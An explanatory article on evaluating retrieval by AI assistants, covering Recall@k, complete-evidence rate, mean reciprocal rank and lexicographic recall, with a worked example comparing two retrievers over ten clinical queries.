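# Recall@k, mean reciprocal rank and the reporting of worst-case failures in evaluating retrieval by AI assistants

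## How does an AI assistant retrieve from records, and how is the retrieval tested?

Recall@k and mean reciprocal rank measure how well a search system finds what a user needs. Recall@k is the share of the relevant items that appear among the first k results, and mean reciprocal rank is higher when the first relevant item is nearer the top of the list. Both come from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that produced search engines, and they now matter for AI assistants because many assistants search stored text, such as past conversations with the user, a patient's notes or a company's files, before they answer. When the search fails, the assistant may give a fluent answer with no sign that the key item was missing. An average over many test questions can look good even if the search fails on the few where an error does serious harm, so evaluators also need ways to report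 the worst results.

An AI assistant can retrieve from records using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* describes a clinical version in which a clinician asks about a particular patient and the system fetches documents from a trusted source, such as health records or clinical guidelines. A language model then writes its answer from the question and those documents.

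### From question to answer

A record is the unit that an AI assistant searches for and returns. It may be a single turn of a conversation, a whole session, a note or a passage from a longer file. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of chat assistants' long-term memory, divides the assistant's work into indexing, retrieval and reading.

Before anyone asks a question, the system indexes the stored material by cutting it into records and preparing each one for searching. Wu and colleagues distinguish the key, which the search compares with the query, from the value, which the search returns. The two can be the same text, but a developer may also add a short list of facts from the conversation to the key, which gives the search more to match. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes a commercial service that by default splits each file into passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or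 a piece of one), with neighbouring passages sharing 400 tokens. Because of this overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next.

The system forms a query from the user's question. Sometimes the query is the question as the user worded it. OpenAI's service can also rewrite the question, for example from "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" to "primary office building height". An older OpenAI file-search tool also breaks a complex question into several searches.

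The retriever, the search component, then scores every candidate record and sorts the records by score. Keyword search scores a record by the words it shares with the query. BM25, the usual formula, gives more weight to words that are rare in the store and adjusts for the length of the record. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the query and each record into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then ranks the records by how close their vectors are to the query's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.

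OpenAI illustrates the difference with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the query and scores 0% on a simple measure of word overlap, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40%. By embedding similarity the order reverses, with 65% for the landing and 28% for the cake. Keyword search has its own strengths, since an exact drug name or file number is often the best clue there is, and many systems therefore use both. Lysenstøen (2026), in *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval*, combined them as

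score = α · z(keyword score) + (1 − α) · z(embedding score)

where z puts the two kinds of score on a common scale and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the keyword part. On LoCoMo, a test with questions about ten long conversations, the combination ranked a relevant session first for 75.2% of questions, against 64.0% for keyword search and 66.4% for the best embedding search alone.

The system passes only the top-ranked records to the language model, and the number it passes is usually the cutoff k. OpenAI's service returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. The older tool passed on up to 20 passages. A relevant record at rank k + 1 doesn't reach the model, so it can't contribute to the answer.

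Finally, the model reads the k records and answers. It can still misread or ignore a record, so a developer cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the search or the reading failed, but can find out by testing the search separately.

### The parts of a retrieval test

Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, traces the method for testing retrieval to 1953, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleague Thorne wanted a "yardstick" for comparing library catalogues. Cleverdon, who worked at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, then tested four ways of indexing a collection of 18,000 papers. He used 1,200 questions, each designed to retrieve one particular paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper.

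For a second collection, Cleverdon took about 200 research papers and asked their authors to write down the question each paper addressed and to rate how relevant each of its references was to that question. Students then checked every document against every question and took any others that looked relevant back to the authors. The collection had 1,400 documents and 221 questions (some accounts give 225), or more than 300,000 pairs to check.

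The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the method on a larger scale. Voorhees (2007) recounts in *TREC* that the defence research agency DARPA asked NIST for a large test collection in 1991, and that NIST proposed an open workshop to go with it. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has run since 1992, and NIST's *Call for Participation* invited teams to another round from February to November 2026.

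A test collection consists of records, queries and relevance judgments, which state which records answer which queries. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 193 retrieval tasks for AI memory, stores these in three plain files. Each line of the judgments file pairs a query's identifier with that of a relevant record. An optional fourth file limits the search to certain records, such as those from the conversation that a query concerns.

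To run the test, the tester loads the records into the system, submits the queries one at a time and saves the ranked list returned for each. A program compares each list with the judgments and scores the query on a chosen measure. The figure in a paper or on a leaderboard is usually the average of these scores over all queries.

Judging which documents are relevant to each query takes most of the labour and causes most of the doubt. A typical TREC collection has at least 800,000 documents and 50 queries, which makes at least 40 million pairs, far too many for people to read. NIST's assessors therefore read only a pool of the top documents (usually 100) from each participating system's list, and the scoring treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant. A new system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that no earlier system ranked highly.

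Wu and colleagues planted the relevant records so that they would not have to search for them. Their experts wrote each question and broke its answer into separate statements. A language model wrote a conversation around each statement, and human editors corrected the conversation and marked where the statement appeared. The testers then hid these sessions among unrelated ones. The relevant sessions are therefore labelled before any system runs. An unrelated session that happened to contain the answer would still count as irrelevant, but this is unlikely because the testers chose unrelated sessions that should not conflict with the planted facts.

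Relevance is also often a matter of degree. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with 105 queries, each a request of several sentences, in which systems returned 100 passages per query. Human assessors graded passages from 0 to 4, giving a 2 to a passage that dealt with one part of the request and a 4 to one that dealt with four or more parts. Measures that use only two categories, relevant and irrelevant, need a cutoff on such a scale. For a dataset that came with graded scores, Zhao and colleagues counted only records scoring at least 7.0 as relevant.

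People also disagree about what is relevant. Sanderson describes a 1950s test in which two groups independently judged the same catalogue entries and reached quite different results, because one group read the queries more liberally. NIST responds to this objection in a set of lecture slides, saying that the tests exist to compare systems, so disagreement matters only where it would change the comparison. That is a fair defence of a leaderboard, but it helps less when a hospital wants to know how often a system will miss an allergy, which depends on the absolute score. Voorhees (2019) argues in *The Evolution of Cranfield* that the method has succeeded largely because of its limitations: ranking documents is close enough to real tasks to be informative, and abstract enough to be cheap and widely applicable.

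### The choice of record

NIST's glossary, *TREC Lingo*, defines a document as "the unit of retrieval" but doesn't specify the unit. An assistant's memory can be divided into many different units, and the choice changes the score even when the conversations, questions and search method stay the same. In *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, Hu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the same keyword search over the LoCoMo conversations five times, each time with larger records. They counted a record as relevant if it contained any relevant turn.

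| Record | Number of records | Recall@10 (%) | Relevant turns in a retrieved relevant record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 5,882 | 51.94 | 100 |
| 2 turns | 3,011 | 64.22 | 51 |
| 4 turns | 1,571 | 74.23 | 27 |
| 8 turns | 848 | 81.23 | 14 |
| Whole session | 272 | 88.91 | 5 |

The score is 37 points higher because the task is easier. Each question concerns one of ten conversations, and an average conversation has about 588 turns but only 27 sessions. Ten results picked at random would cover less than 2% of the turns but about 37% of the sessions. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against comparing recall levels between the rows. Retrieving sessions also leaves more work for the language model, which has to find the relevant turns itself. The last column shows that about one turn in twenty in a relevant session bears on the question.

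Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on their own test. Recall@5 was 0.582 when each record was one exchange (a user message and its reply) and 0.706 when it was a session. Neither size is right for every purpose. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a trade-off across memory systems, in which small records separate a remark from its context and large ones make it hard to find among other text. In *TiMem* (2026), answer quality fell as the stored segments grew. The issue predates chat assistants. According to NIST's *Overview* of a 1999 question-answering evaluation, simple word matching was adequate when a system could return 250 bytes of text, about a paragraph, but 50-byte answers needed more sophisticated processing.

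Even when the record is a whole session, results depend on how the search scores it. Lysenstøen compared two ways of scoring sessions, using the same embedding model and the same text. Averaging the vectors of all the turns in a session ranked a relevant session first for 42.7% of questions. Scoring each session by its best-matching turn raised that to 66.4%. Published tests also use different units. In the collection of Zhao and colleagues, LoCoMo uses turns, LongMemEval uses sessions and a set of questions about scientific papers uses paragraphs. A Recall@10 of 80% therefore means little unless the report states which unit was retrieved.

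### Ten queries at a clinic

An imaginary clinic wants an assistant that answers staff questions from patients' notes, and it must choose between two retrievers, System A and System B. Each note counts as one record. The clinic's testers write ten queries about a patient, read all the notes and mark the relevant one for each query. Every query has exactly one relevant note, as in Cleverdon's test with 1,200 questions. For query 10 the testers mark only the latest dosing note, since the older ones give doses that no longer apply. Each system returns a ranked list of ten notes per query, and the table gives the rank of the relevant note in that list.

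| Query | What the clinician asks about | Rank in System A | Rank in System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date of the last tetanus vaccination | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Most recent cholesterol result | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Reason for last year's knee X-ray | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Name of the physiotherapist | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Date of the next eye examination | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Preferred pharmacy | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Emergency contact | 1 | 2 |
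| 8 | Result of the last hearing test | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | Penicillin allergy | not returned | 3 |
| 10 | Current dose of a blood thinner | not returned | 3 |

System A does as well as any retriever could on the eight routine queries, but when a clinician asks its assistant about penicillin, the model answers without the allergy note. System B ranks that note third, so the note reaches the model only if the assistant passes on at least three records. System B also ranks an irrelevant note above the right one on half of the routine queries.

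## What does Recall@k measure, and who needs every relevant record?

Recall@k measures how much of the relevant material reaches the language model. For a single query,

Recall@k = relevant records in the top k ÷ all relevant records for the query

and the score for a test is the average over its queries. The order of the records within the top k has no effect on the score. Irrelevant records lower it only by taking places that relevant ones could have had.

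Suppose a clinician asks which medicines have given a patient a bad reaction. Three notes are relevant, each about a different medicine, and the search ranks them 1st, 4th and 9th. If the assistant gives the model the top five notes, the model receives two of the three relevant ones, so Recall@5 is 2/3. Hit rate@k is the share of queries with at least one relevant record in the top k, and complete-evidence rate@k is the share with all of them there, so at k = 5 this query counts towards the first but not the second.

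| k | Recall@k | Hit | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 5 the query counts as a success under hit rate and a failure under complete evidence, and the clinician gets a list with one medicine missing. Recall is never lower than complete evidence or higher than hit rate. All three are equal when a query has only one relevant record, as every query in the clinic's ten-query test does. So at k = 5 System A scores 0.8 on all three measures and System B scores 1.0. The difference comes entirely from System A's two total misses, the penicillin allergy and the blood thinner.

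### One name for several measures

Authors use the word "recall" for all three quantities. Cherif's *AgentMemBench* (2026) describes Recall@k as whether the reference turn is among the top k memories, which is a hit, but its formula is for the fraction. Hebb Mind, an open-source memory project, labels its scores "R@k (any)", which marks them as hit rates. *LongMemEval Results*, a page from hyperb1iss' project, reports a hit rate@5 of 100% and a Recall@5 (the fraction) of 96.96% for the same run over 500 questions. *PERSIST* (2026), a test of memory in spoken dialogue, has separate formulas for the fraction and for complete evidence, which it calls EM@k. The confusion is older than AI memory. *Three approaches to measuring recall on the Web* (2020), a review that concentrates on search engines, found five definitions of recall.

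The choice between counting questions with any relevant record and counting those with every relevant record matters most when answers draw on several records. Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, checked whether the 30 conversation turns closest to each LoCoMo question held the evidence for it. Those turns included at least one relevant turn for 88.5% of questions and every relevant turn for 76.9%. For multi-hop questions, whose answers combine facts from different places, the figures were 88.4% and 42.8%. The hit rate, which requires only one relevant turn, was therefore almost the same for multi-hop questions as for all questions, even though the search missed some of the evidence for more than half of the multi-hop questions.

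Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026), in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, give "Does this person behave irresponsibly?" as an example of a question that one record may not answer. An episode about health precautions and another about work obligations may together support an answer that neither justifies alone. A search that finds only one of them scores a hit and a recall of 1/2, but the model still doesn't have enough evidence to draw a conclusion.

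Some recent tests don't match records, because memory systems may store summaries or extracted facts instead of the original turns. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) reports recall over the marked pieces of evidence and adds a "sufficiency" score, which is 1 if the ten retrieved items together contain enough to answer the question.

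*MemCog* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the original definition. In its test, the assistant sees a remark by the user and must name up to five related facts from earlier conversations. Each remark has exactly three correct facts. A second language model decides whether each correct fact has a "semantically identical or highly similar" match in the assistant's list, and Recall@5 is the share of correct facts with a match. Li and colleagues' own system scored 59.51%. Because the assistant writes the list itself, the score depends on its search, its choice of what to mention and how the second model judges similarity.

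The choice of judge may have a sizeable effect on the result. Li and colleagues also had both a language model and human raters score precision, the quality of the facts that the assistant named. The language model ranked a system that simply read the full conversation history second of eight, with a score of 85.06, while the human raters ranked it last, with 72.65. A tester who uses a model to judge recall should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

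### The choice of k

Sharma and Lall treat k as the number of turns the answering model reads. They used a model to reorder the 30 candidate turns for each LoCoMo question by relevance. This raised answer accuracy by 17.4 points when the answering model read only three turns, but by 1.5 points when it read twenty, because twenty turns include most of the evidence in almost any order.

A single cutoff can also decide which system wins, so testers often report recall at several. In the clinic's test the winner changes between k = 1 and k = 3:

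| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@k, System A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recall@k, System B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Twists and Turns* (2026), a test of memory in exploration tasks, found a similar reversal between real systems. Its own method had the highest recall at k = 5, but a rival, HippoRAG2, was ahead at k = 20, by 0.591 to 0.550. Each result was a window of ten dialogue turns, so a model would have to read up to 200 turns to benefit from HippoRAG2's higher recall.

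Recall can only rise or stay level as k grows, and the shape of that curve helps a developer find the fault. If recall keeps rising, relevant records are in the list but ranked too low, so a larger k or better ordering would help. If it stays flat, the missing records are nowhere near the top. Hebb Mind's hit rate on LongMemEval was 82.8% at k = 1 and 84.4% at every reported cutoff from 3 to 10. Its developers concluded that the search was failing to find some sessions at all, which reordering could not fix.

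If k is at least the number of records in the store, every system has perfect recall. Noqta, a technology website, reports that the memory system MemPalace scored 100% on LoCoMo with k = 50, but that each search had only 19 to 32 candidates.

In many systems, a fast search collects a long list of candidates, and a slower model picks a few of them for the answering model. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko measured recall at both stages on 108 multi-hop questions about real people's conversations, with 327 relevant turns. The baseline system's 60 candidates included 172 of those turns, and the ten turns it sent to the answering model included 114. The candidates contained all the evidence for 50 questions, and the final ten contained all of it for 36. So for 14 questions, the search found all the evidence and the second stage dropped some of it. Recall@60 would count turns that the answering model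 never saw.

A small k also limits the score. If a query has m relevant records, with m larger than k, recall cannot exceed k/m. *PERSIST* notes that Recall@1 is at most 50% for a question with two relevant utterances. The limit is far lower in traditional search collections. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, used a 2017 TREC collection with an average of 180 relevant documents per query. For a query with 180, the highest possible Recall@10 is 5.6%.

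Some evaluators remove the ceiling by dividing by k whenever k is smaller than m. Diaz and colleagues object that the result is precision, the share of the returned records that are relevant. In the query about bad reactions, this would raise the score at k = 1 from 1/3 to 1, although the search would still have returned only one of the three medicines. It is better to leave the ceiling in place and report it, because it shows that the reading budget is too small for the question.

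### Averages and missing judgements

Recall@k usually gives every query the same weight. Some papers instead pool the records from all queries and divide the number of relevant records found by the total number of relevant records. Suppose a search finds the only relevant record for one query and three of the nine relevant records for another. The average per query is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67, and the pooled figure is 4/10, or 0.40.

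Per-question and pooled recall can differ noticeably. On their 108 questions, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko report a per-question Recall@5 of 0.409 for the baseline and a pooled recall of 0.349 in the final ten turns. Reading five more turns cannot lower recall, so the drop must come from the weighting. The search did worse on questions with many relevant turns, and pooling gives those questions more weight.

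Pooling can also hide failures on small queries. A commenter on The Noisy Channel's *In Defense of Recall* (2009), who was trying to find every research article that mentions a given gene, called both averages misleading. Mentions of the gene p53 are common and easy to find, while a mouse gene called "at" is much harder to search for. In a pooled average, the thousands of easy mentions would outweigh those of the hard gene.

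Queries with no relevant record need a separate rule because the Recall@k formula would divide by zero. *PERSIST* leaves them out of its retrieval scores. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko score them as 0, which lowers the average even when the search made no errors.

Recall also requires a count of all the relevant records, including those that no system found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate recall confidence intervals*, points out that assessors rarely have the means to count them all. An incomplete count can raise or lower the score. If the annotators in the example overlook the note at rank 9, the query seems to have two relevant notes, both in the top five, and its Recall@5 rises from 2/3 to 1. If they overlook the note at rank 1 instead, the score falls to 1/2. TREC's pooling tends to make recall too high, though it may make the recall of a new kind of search system too low.

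Li and colleagues checked their lists of correct facts by asking three other language models to choose the three best facts for each of 200 remarks. On 96% of the remarks, most of the models agreed with the official list on at least two facts. That is weaker evidence of completeness than it sounds, because a model could differ on one of the three facts and still count as agreeing.

Records that repeat the same information cause a related difficulty. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks which hotels came up while planning a trip. The same hotel may appear in the first suggestions, in a later comparison and in the final decision, and any one mention may be enough. Recall@k penalises a system for leaving out duplicates if the annotators mark all three mentions as relevant, and for finding a different mention instead of the marked one if they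 mark only one.

*Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) deals with this by counting claims instead of messages. For each of 606 questions, its annotators listed the claims the answer needs and accepted an alternative message only if it established the same claim by itself. They found possible alternatives by searching the conversation for the known answer, filtered them with a language model and checked the doubtful cases by hand. This takes more work than marking single turns, but the score better reflects how much of the information needed for the answer was retrieved.

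### The case against recall

Even with perfect judgements, recall may measure something that few searchers want. Cooper (1968) proposed counting the irrelevant documents that a person must look through before finding the number of relevant ones they want. *Expected search length*, a textbook page on his proposal, lists the possible needs as one relevant document, a particular number, all of them or a given proportion. In the example with relevant notes at ranks 1, 4 and 9, Recall@5 is 2/3 however many notes a clinician wants. But a clinician who wants one relevant note reads no irrelevant ones, while one who wants two reads two irrelevant notes and one who wants all three reads six.

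Cooper later argued that the user's own assessment of how useful the results were would be a near-ideal measure, if anyone could quantify it properly. Recall does badly by that standard. Moffat and Zobel, who introduced a rival measure called rank-biased precision, object that users of a real system cannot judge recall, because they see what the system returned but have no way of knowing what it left out.

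In their 2009 essay *Against Recall*, Zobel, Moffat and Park called recall "indefensible" as a measure for ranked results. They argued that people who appeal to recall have one of several other things in mind: persistence (how far down the list a user will read), cardinality (how many relevant items the user finds), coverage (how many meanings of the query the results serve), density (how closely the relevant items sit together in the ranking) or totality (whether the user finds everything).

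Defenders of recall usually interpret it as totality, the need to find every relevant document, and give examples such as a lawyer looking for precedents or a doctor looking for studies. According to the essay, as quoted by The Noisy Channel, such a searcher is dissatisfied with anything less than everything. A recall of 90% is then "of no comfort" compared with 80%, because the searcher worries about the documents still missing.

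The Noisy Channel, a blog about search, replied that people more often aspire to total recall than require it. Its author described a search during his wife's pregnancy, when the couple had to decide whether the risk of a difficult birth justified a Caesarean section. They found no analysis that compared the risks, could not tell whether one existed and did not know when to stop looking. They didn't need every relevant page, but better recall could have changed their decision. Partial recall also has some value in legal practice. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, describe the aim of computer-assisted document review as finding as much relevant information as possible with reasonable effort, traditionally with a minimum acceptable recall.

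In *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, Soergel rejected Cooper's standard and argued that a search system should improve how well people perform their tasks, whether or not they feel satisfied. On that view, recall is unimportant or even harmful in many searches and vital in others. This view suits the clinic, where a clinician who has never heard of a patient's penicillin allergy may be happy with an answer that omits it. Users' inability to judge recall is therefore a reason to measure it in advance, on test queries whose relevant records are known. According to The Noisy Channel's *CIKM 2011 Industry Event Stephen Robertson on Why Recall Matters* (2011), the retrieval researcher Stephen Robertson urged developers to show users evidence of recall and to predict it for any point at which they might stop reading.

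### The searcher whom the ranking serves worst

Diaz and colleagues accept that recall has no settled meaning, and they defend a meaning that the 2009 essay criticized, recall as totality. They ask how quickly a searcher could find every relevant item. This depends only on the position of the lowest-ranked relevant item, because anyone who reads that far has already passed all the others.

Their measure, total search efficiency (TSE), is

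TSE = e(p<sub>m</sub>)

where m is the number of relevant items, p<sub>m</sub> is the rank of the lowest of them and e is a function that falls as the rank gets deeper, to reflect the falling chance that a searcher reads that far. One simple choice is e(rank) = 1/rank. For relevant notes at ranks 1, 4 and 9, TSE is then 1/9. Moving the first note down to rank 3 changes nothing, and moving the last one up to rank 5 raises the score to 1/5. Reciprocal rank works the other way round, because it depends only on the highest-ranked relevant item. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (2023) accordingly interprets it as the best case over possible users.

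Diaz and colleagues link recall to the worst-served searcher by treating a relevant item as one that might be useful to somebody who enters the query. Two people who type "salsa" may want a recipe and a dance class. Even among people interested in the same topic, one may already know the first document, and another may need a single crucial document that only they would recognise. Diaz and colleagues therefore imagine a separate searcher for every combination of one or more relevant items, which gives 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 searchers for m relevant items.

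Three relevant notes give seven possible searchers, one for each combination of notes that could be useful. Each searcher's score is 1 divided by the rank of the first note useful to them. Four of the seven can use the note at rank 1, so they score 1. Two can use the note at rank 4 but not the one at rank 1, so they score 1/4. The last can use only the note at rank 9 and scores 1/9, which is the TSE of the ranking. Diaz and colleagues prove that the lowest score equals TSE for a broad family of measures, so it can be found without checking every combination.

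They connect this with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off person. They consider searchers who all share one query, while Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, applies the principle across queries to find those that a system serves worst.

#### Unretrieved items and ties

TSE needs a rank for every relevant item, but most systems return only the top of the ranking. Diaz and colleagues place the missing items at the bottom of the collection. If a system returns three of six relevant items at ranks 2, 3 and 8, from a collection of n items, they place the other three at ranks n − 2, n − 1 and n. They reject the optimistic alternative, which places missing items just after the last item returned, because a system could then improve its score by returning fewer results.

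Under this pessimistic placement, any two systems that each miss at least one relevant item have the same lowest rank, n, and so the same TSE. To break such ties, Diaz and colleagues use leximin, a rule from social choice theory that compares the worst-off first, then the next worst-off if those are equal, and so on. They call the resulting method lexicographic recall, or lexirecall.

Suppose one system ranks the three relevant notes 1st, 4th and 9th, and another ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 9th. Both systems rank their last relevant note 9th, so lexirecall is decided by the next pair up, 4th and 3rd, and the second system does better. Recall@5 is 2/3 for both. The first system has the higher reciprocal rank because it puts a relevant note at the top.

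When lists are short, lexirecall first favours the system that misses fewer relevant records, because it places each missed record in one of the bottom ranks. It compares the ranks of the records found only if both systems miss the same number. For each query, it gives a preference between two rankings instead of a score, so a tester reports how often one system beats the other.

#### How well lexirecall separates systems

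To test whether other measures reflect how well a ranking serves the worst-off searcher, Diaz and colleagues simulated 10,000 queries, each with 5 to 50 relevant items and a pair of random rankings. In collections of 100,000 items, Recall@1000 gave the higher score to the ranking that was better for the worst-off searcher in only 17.9% of pairs. Average precision and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), two common measures that consider the whole ranking, did so in about 55%. TSE did so in every pair by definition, because it equals the worst-off searcher's score.

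Recall@1000 does so badly here mainly because it depends only on the first 1,000 results, so it often gives two rankings the same score. With ten relevant items in a collection of a million, two random rankings tie on Recall@1000 98% of the time, because each has about a 99% chance of placing none of the ten in its first 1,000 and scoring 0. They tie on lexirecall only if their relevant items occupy exactly the same ten ranks, which practically never happens.

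Real search systems put relevant items nearer the top, so random rankings exaggerate the problem. Diaz and colleagues therefore also compared real systems on 21 TREC collections and seven recommendation data sets, each with 39 to 17,564 requests. Lexirecall still produced substantially fewer ties than Recall@1000, and about as many as average precision and NDCG. When systems returned long lists, it also produced statistically significant differences between more pairs of systems than existing recall measures did. This advantage was slight under standard tests but clear under a method designed for many simultaneous comparisons. It disappeared as the lists became shorter.

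To imitate incomplete judgements, they then removed relevance labels at random, leaving at least one per query, and averaged the results of ten samples. Ties increased much faster for Recall@1000 than for lexirecall. Lexirecall's advantage was less consistent when they checked whether each measure still preferred the same rankings as it had with all the labels. Recall@1000 did about as well as lexirecall on the search collections until few labels remained, and as well or better on the recommendation data. Lexirecall thus makes fuller use of existing labels, but it cannot account for a relevant record that nobody has labelled. Diaz and colleagues say that recall evaluation depends critically on comprehensive labels.

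### When an assistant needs every record

Diaz and colleagues imagine a patient searcher who can always read further, and for whom a relevant item at rank 30 is better than one at rank 300. An assistant whose language model reads only the top ten records gains nothing from either. Much of lexirecall's extra sensitivity comes from such deep ranks, and Diaz and colleagues recommend long result lists for any measure of recall.

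Their argument still holds if e is a step function, equal to 1 down to rank k and 0 below it. TSE is then 1 when the lowest-ranked relevant record is in the top k, and 0 otherwise. Its average over queries is the complete-evidence rate@k. This rate also addresses the complaint about 90% and 80%, because an incomplete set scores 0.

A full medication list is the clearest case of needing every relevant record. Suppose six notes each record a different medicine that a patient currently takes, and a pharmacist asks the assistant for the list before approving a new prescription. If the model reads only five of the notes, it can write a fluent list of five medicines, and the pharmacist has no reason to suspect a sixth. Recall is 0.83, but the answer is unsafe if the new medicine interacts with the missing one. Different searchers may also need different notes. One colleague may be worried about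 bleeding and another about the patient's kidneys, so any of the six notes could be the one that matters.

The case for requiring every relevant record is much weaker when records repeat one another. If a patient's blood group appears in eight notes, the model needs only one of them, so the hit rate is the right measure. A complete-evidence rate would count the search as a failure if it missed any of the eight. For a broad request, such as a summary of what a patient has said about sleep, each additional note improves the answer a little, so the fraction found is more informative than either all-or-nothing measure. A test that mixes these kinds of question should report the results for each kind separately.

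Testers who want to measure whether a search finds all the evidence need to read every note about the patient, because if they overlook a single medicine, a search that missed it can appear to succeed. They should also compare k with the number of records that each question requires. If a patient takes fourteen medicines, each recorded in its own note, no ranking can give the full list to a model that reads only ten notes.

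An assistant can partly solve this problem by searching more than once. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko's method, EviCover, splits a question into up to four requirements, searches for those it has not yet met, and then picks ten turns that complement one another. It raised pooled recall from 0.526 to 0.575 among the 60 candidates, and from 0.349 to 0.379 in the ten turns that the answering model read. More than 60% of the relevant turns were still missing from those ten, so repeated searching alone would not make a medication list safe.

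## What does mean reciprocal rank measure, and may it be averaged?

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how near the top of the list a searcher finds the first relevant record. For a single query,

reciprocal rank = 1 ÷ rank of the first relevant record

or 0 if the search returns no relevant record. A first relevant record at rank 1 scores 1, at rank 2 it scores 1/2 and at rank 10 it scores 1/10. MRR is the average of these scores over the test queries.

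The formula models a searcher who reads down the list and stops at the first relevant record, so nothing below that record affects the score. For the query about bad reactions to medicines, with relevant notes at ranks 1, 4 and 9, the reciprocal rank is 1. It would still be 1 if the search had missed the other two notes, so reciprocal rank is a poor measure for a clinician who needs all three. It suits a clinician who wants a fact that a single note can supply, such as the date of a vaccination.

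### Two early uses at TREC

NIST used MRR to score the question-answering track of TREC-8 in 1999, which NIST describes as the first large-scale evaluation of question answering that was not limited to one subject area. According to NIST's *Question Answering Track*, each system received 200 factual questions and returned up to five ranked responses to each. Each response was a short text string and a document identifier. The most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions.

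With five responses, a question can have only six scores: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0. NIST's slide *Reciprocal Rank* lists this property of the measure and two others: a system gets no credit for further correct answers after the first, and none for detecting that it has no answer. Suppose a clinician asks about a latex allergy and no note mentions one. A search that returns nothing and a search that returns five irrelevant notes both score 0, although the irrelevant notes could mislead the language model. Testers who care about such queries have to score them separately.

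The slide also lists as advantages that a question with no correct response causes no difficulty, because it scores 0, and that the scores "average well". Eighteen years later, researchers began to dispute whether the scores should be averaged.

In 2001, NIST applied MRR to known-item search, in which the user is looking for one particular item. NIST's *Known Item Search Evaluation* explains that using the reciprocal instead of the rank keeps the score within bounds and emphasises the differences that matter. An average of plain ranks has no upper limit, so one target at rank 1,000 can outweigh hundreds of good results. NIST also reported how many times the target came first and how many times the system never retrieved it.

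The clinic's ten queries are known-item searches too, since each has exactly one relevant note. NIST's three figures, with Recall@5 added, are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Relevant note ranked first | 8 | 4 |
| Relevant note not returned | 2 | 0 |
| Recall@5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

System A has an MRR of (8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.8, and System B has an MRR of (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3)/10 ≈ 0.67. The clinic should choose System A if it goes by MRR, but System B if it goes by Recall@5.

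The reversal comes from the size of the steps between ranks. On four routine queries, such as the preferred pharmacy, System B ranks the right note second instead of first and loses 1/2 each time. On the penicillin allergy and the blood thinner, it finds notes that System A never returns, but at rank 3 each earns only 1/3. System B therefore loses 2 points and gains 0.67, a net loss of 1.33 over ten queries. Under MRR, moving the pharmacy note from first to second lowers the total more than finding the allergy note at rank 3 raises it. Readers can see this trade in the table's two counts, but not in the average alone.

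### Cutoffs and related measures

Published scores often have a cutoff, as in MRR@10, which gives a query 0 if none of the top ten records is relevant. The cutoff affects MRR less than it affects recall. A relevant record at rank 11 would score 1/11, so a longer list can add at most about 0.09 to a query's score, but the same record could raise that query's recall from 0 to 1. At a cutoff of 1, MRR is the same as accuracy@1, the share of queries whose top record is relevant. System B scores 0.40 at that cutoff, 0.60 at a cutoff of 2 and 0.67 from 3 onwards. System A stays ahead because it scores 0.80 at every cutoff.

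MRR is also the reciprocal of the harmonic mean of the ranks, a kind of average in which small numbers count most. System B's harmonic mean rank is 1/0.67, or 1.5, while its ordinary mean rank is 1.8. If System A's two missing notes count as infinitely far down the list, its harmonic mean rank is 1.25, but its ordinary mean rank is infinite.

When a query has only one relevant record, reciprocal rank equals average precision, a measure that takes every relevant record into account. To calculate it, the tester goes down the list, works out at each relevant record what share of the records so far are relevant, and averages those shares. A single relevant record at rank 4 gives a share of 1/4, the same as its reciprocal rank. With relevant records at ranks 1, 4 and 9, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/9, so average precision is 0.61 while reciprocal rank is 1.

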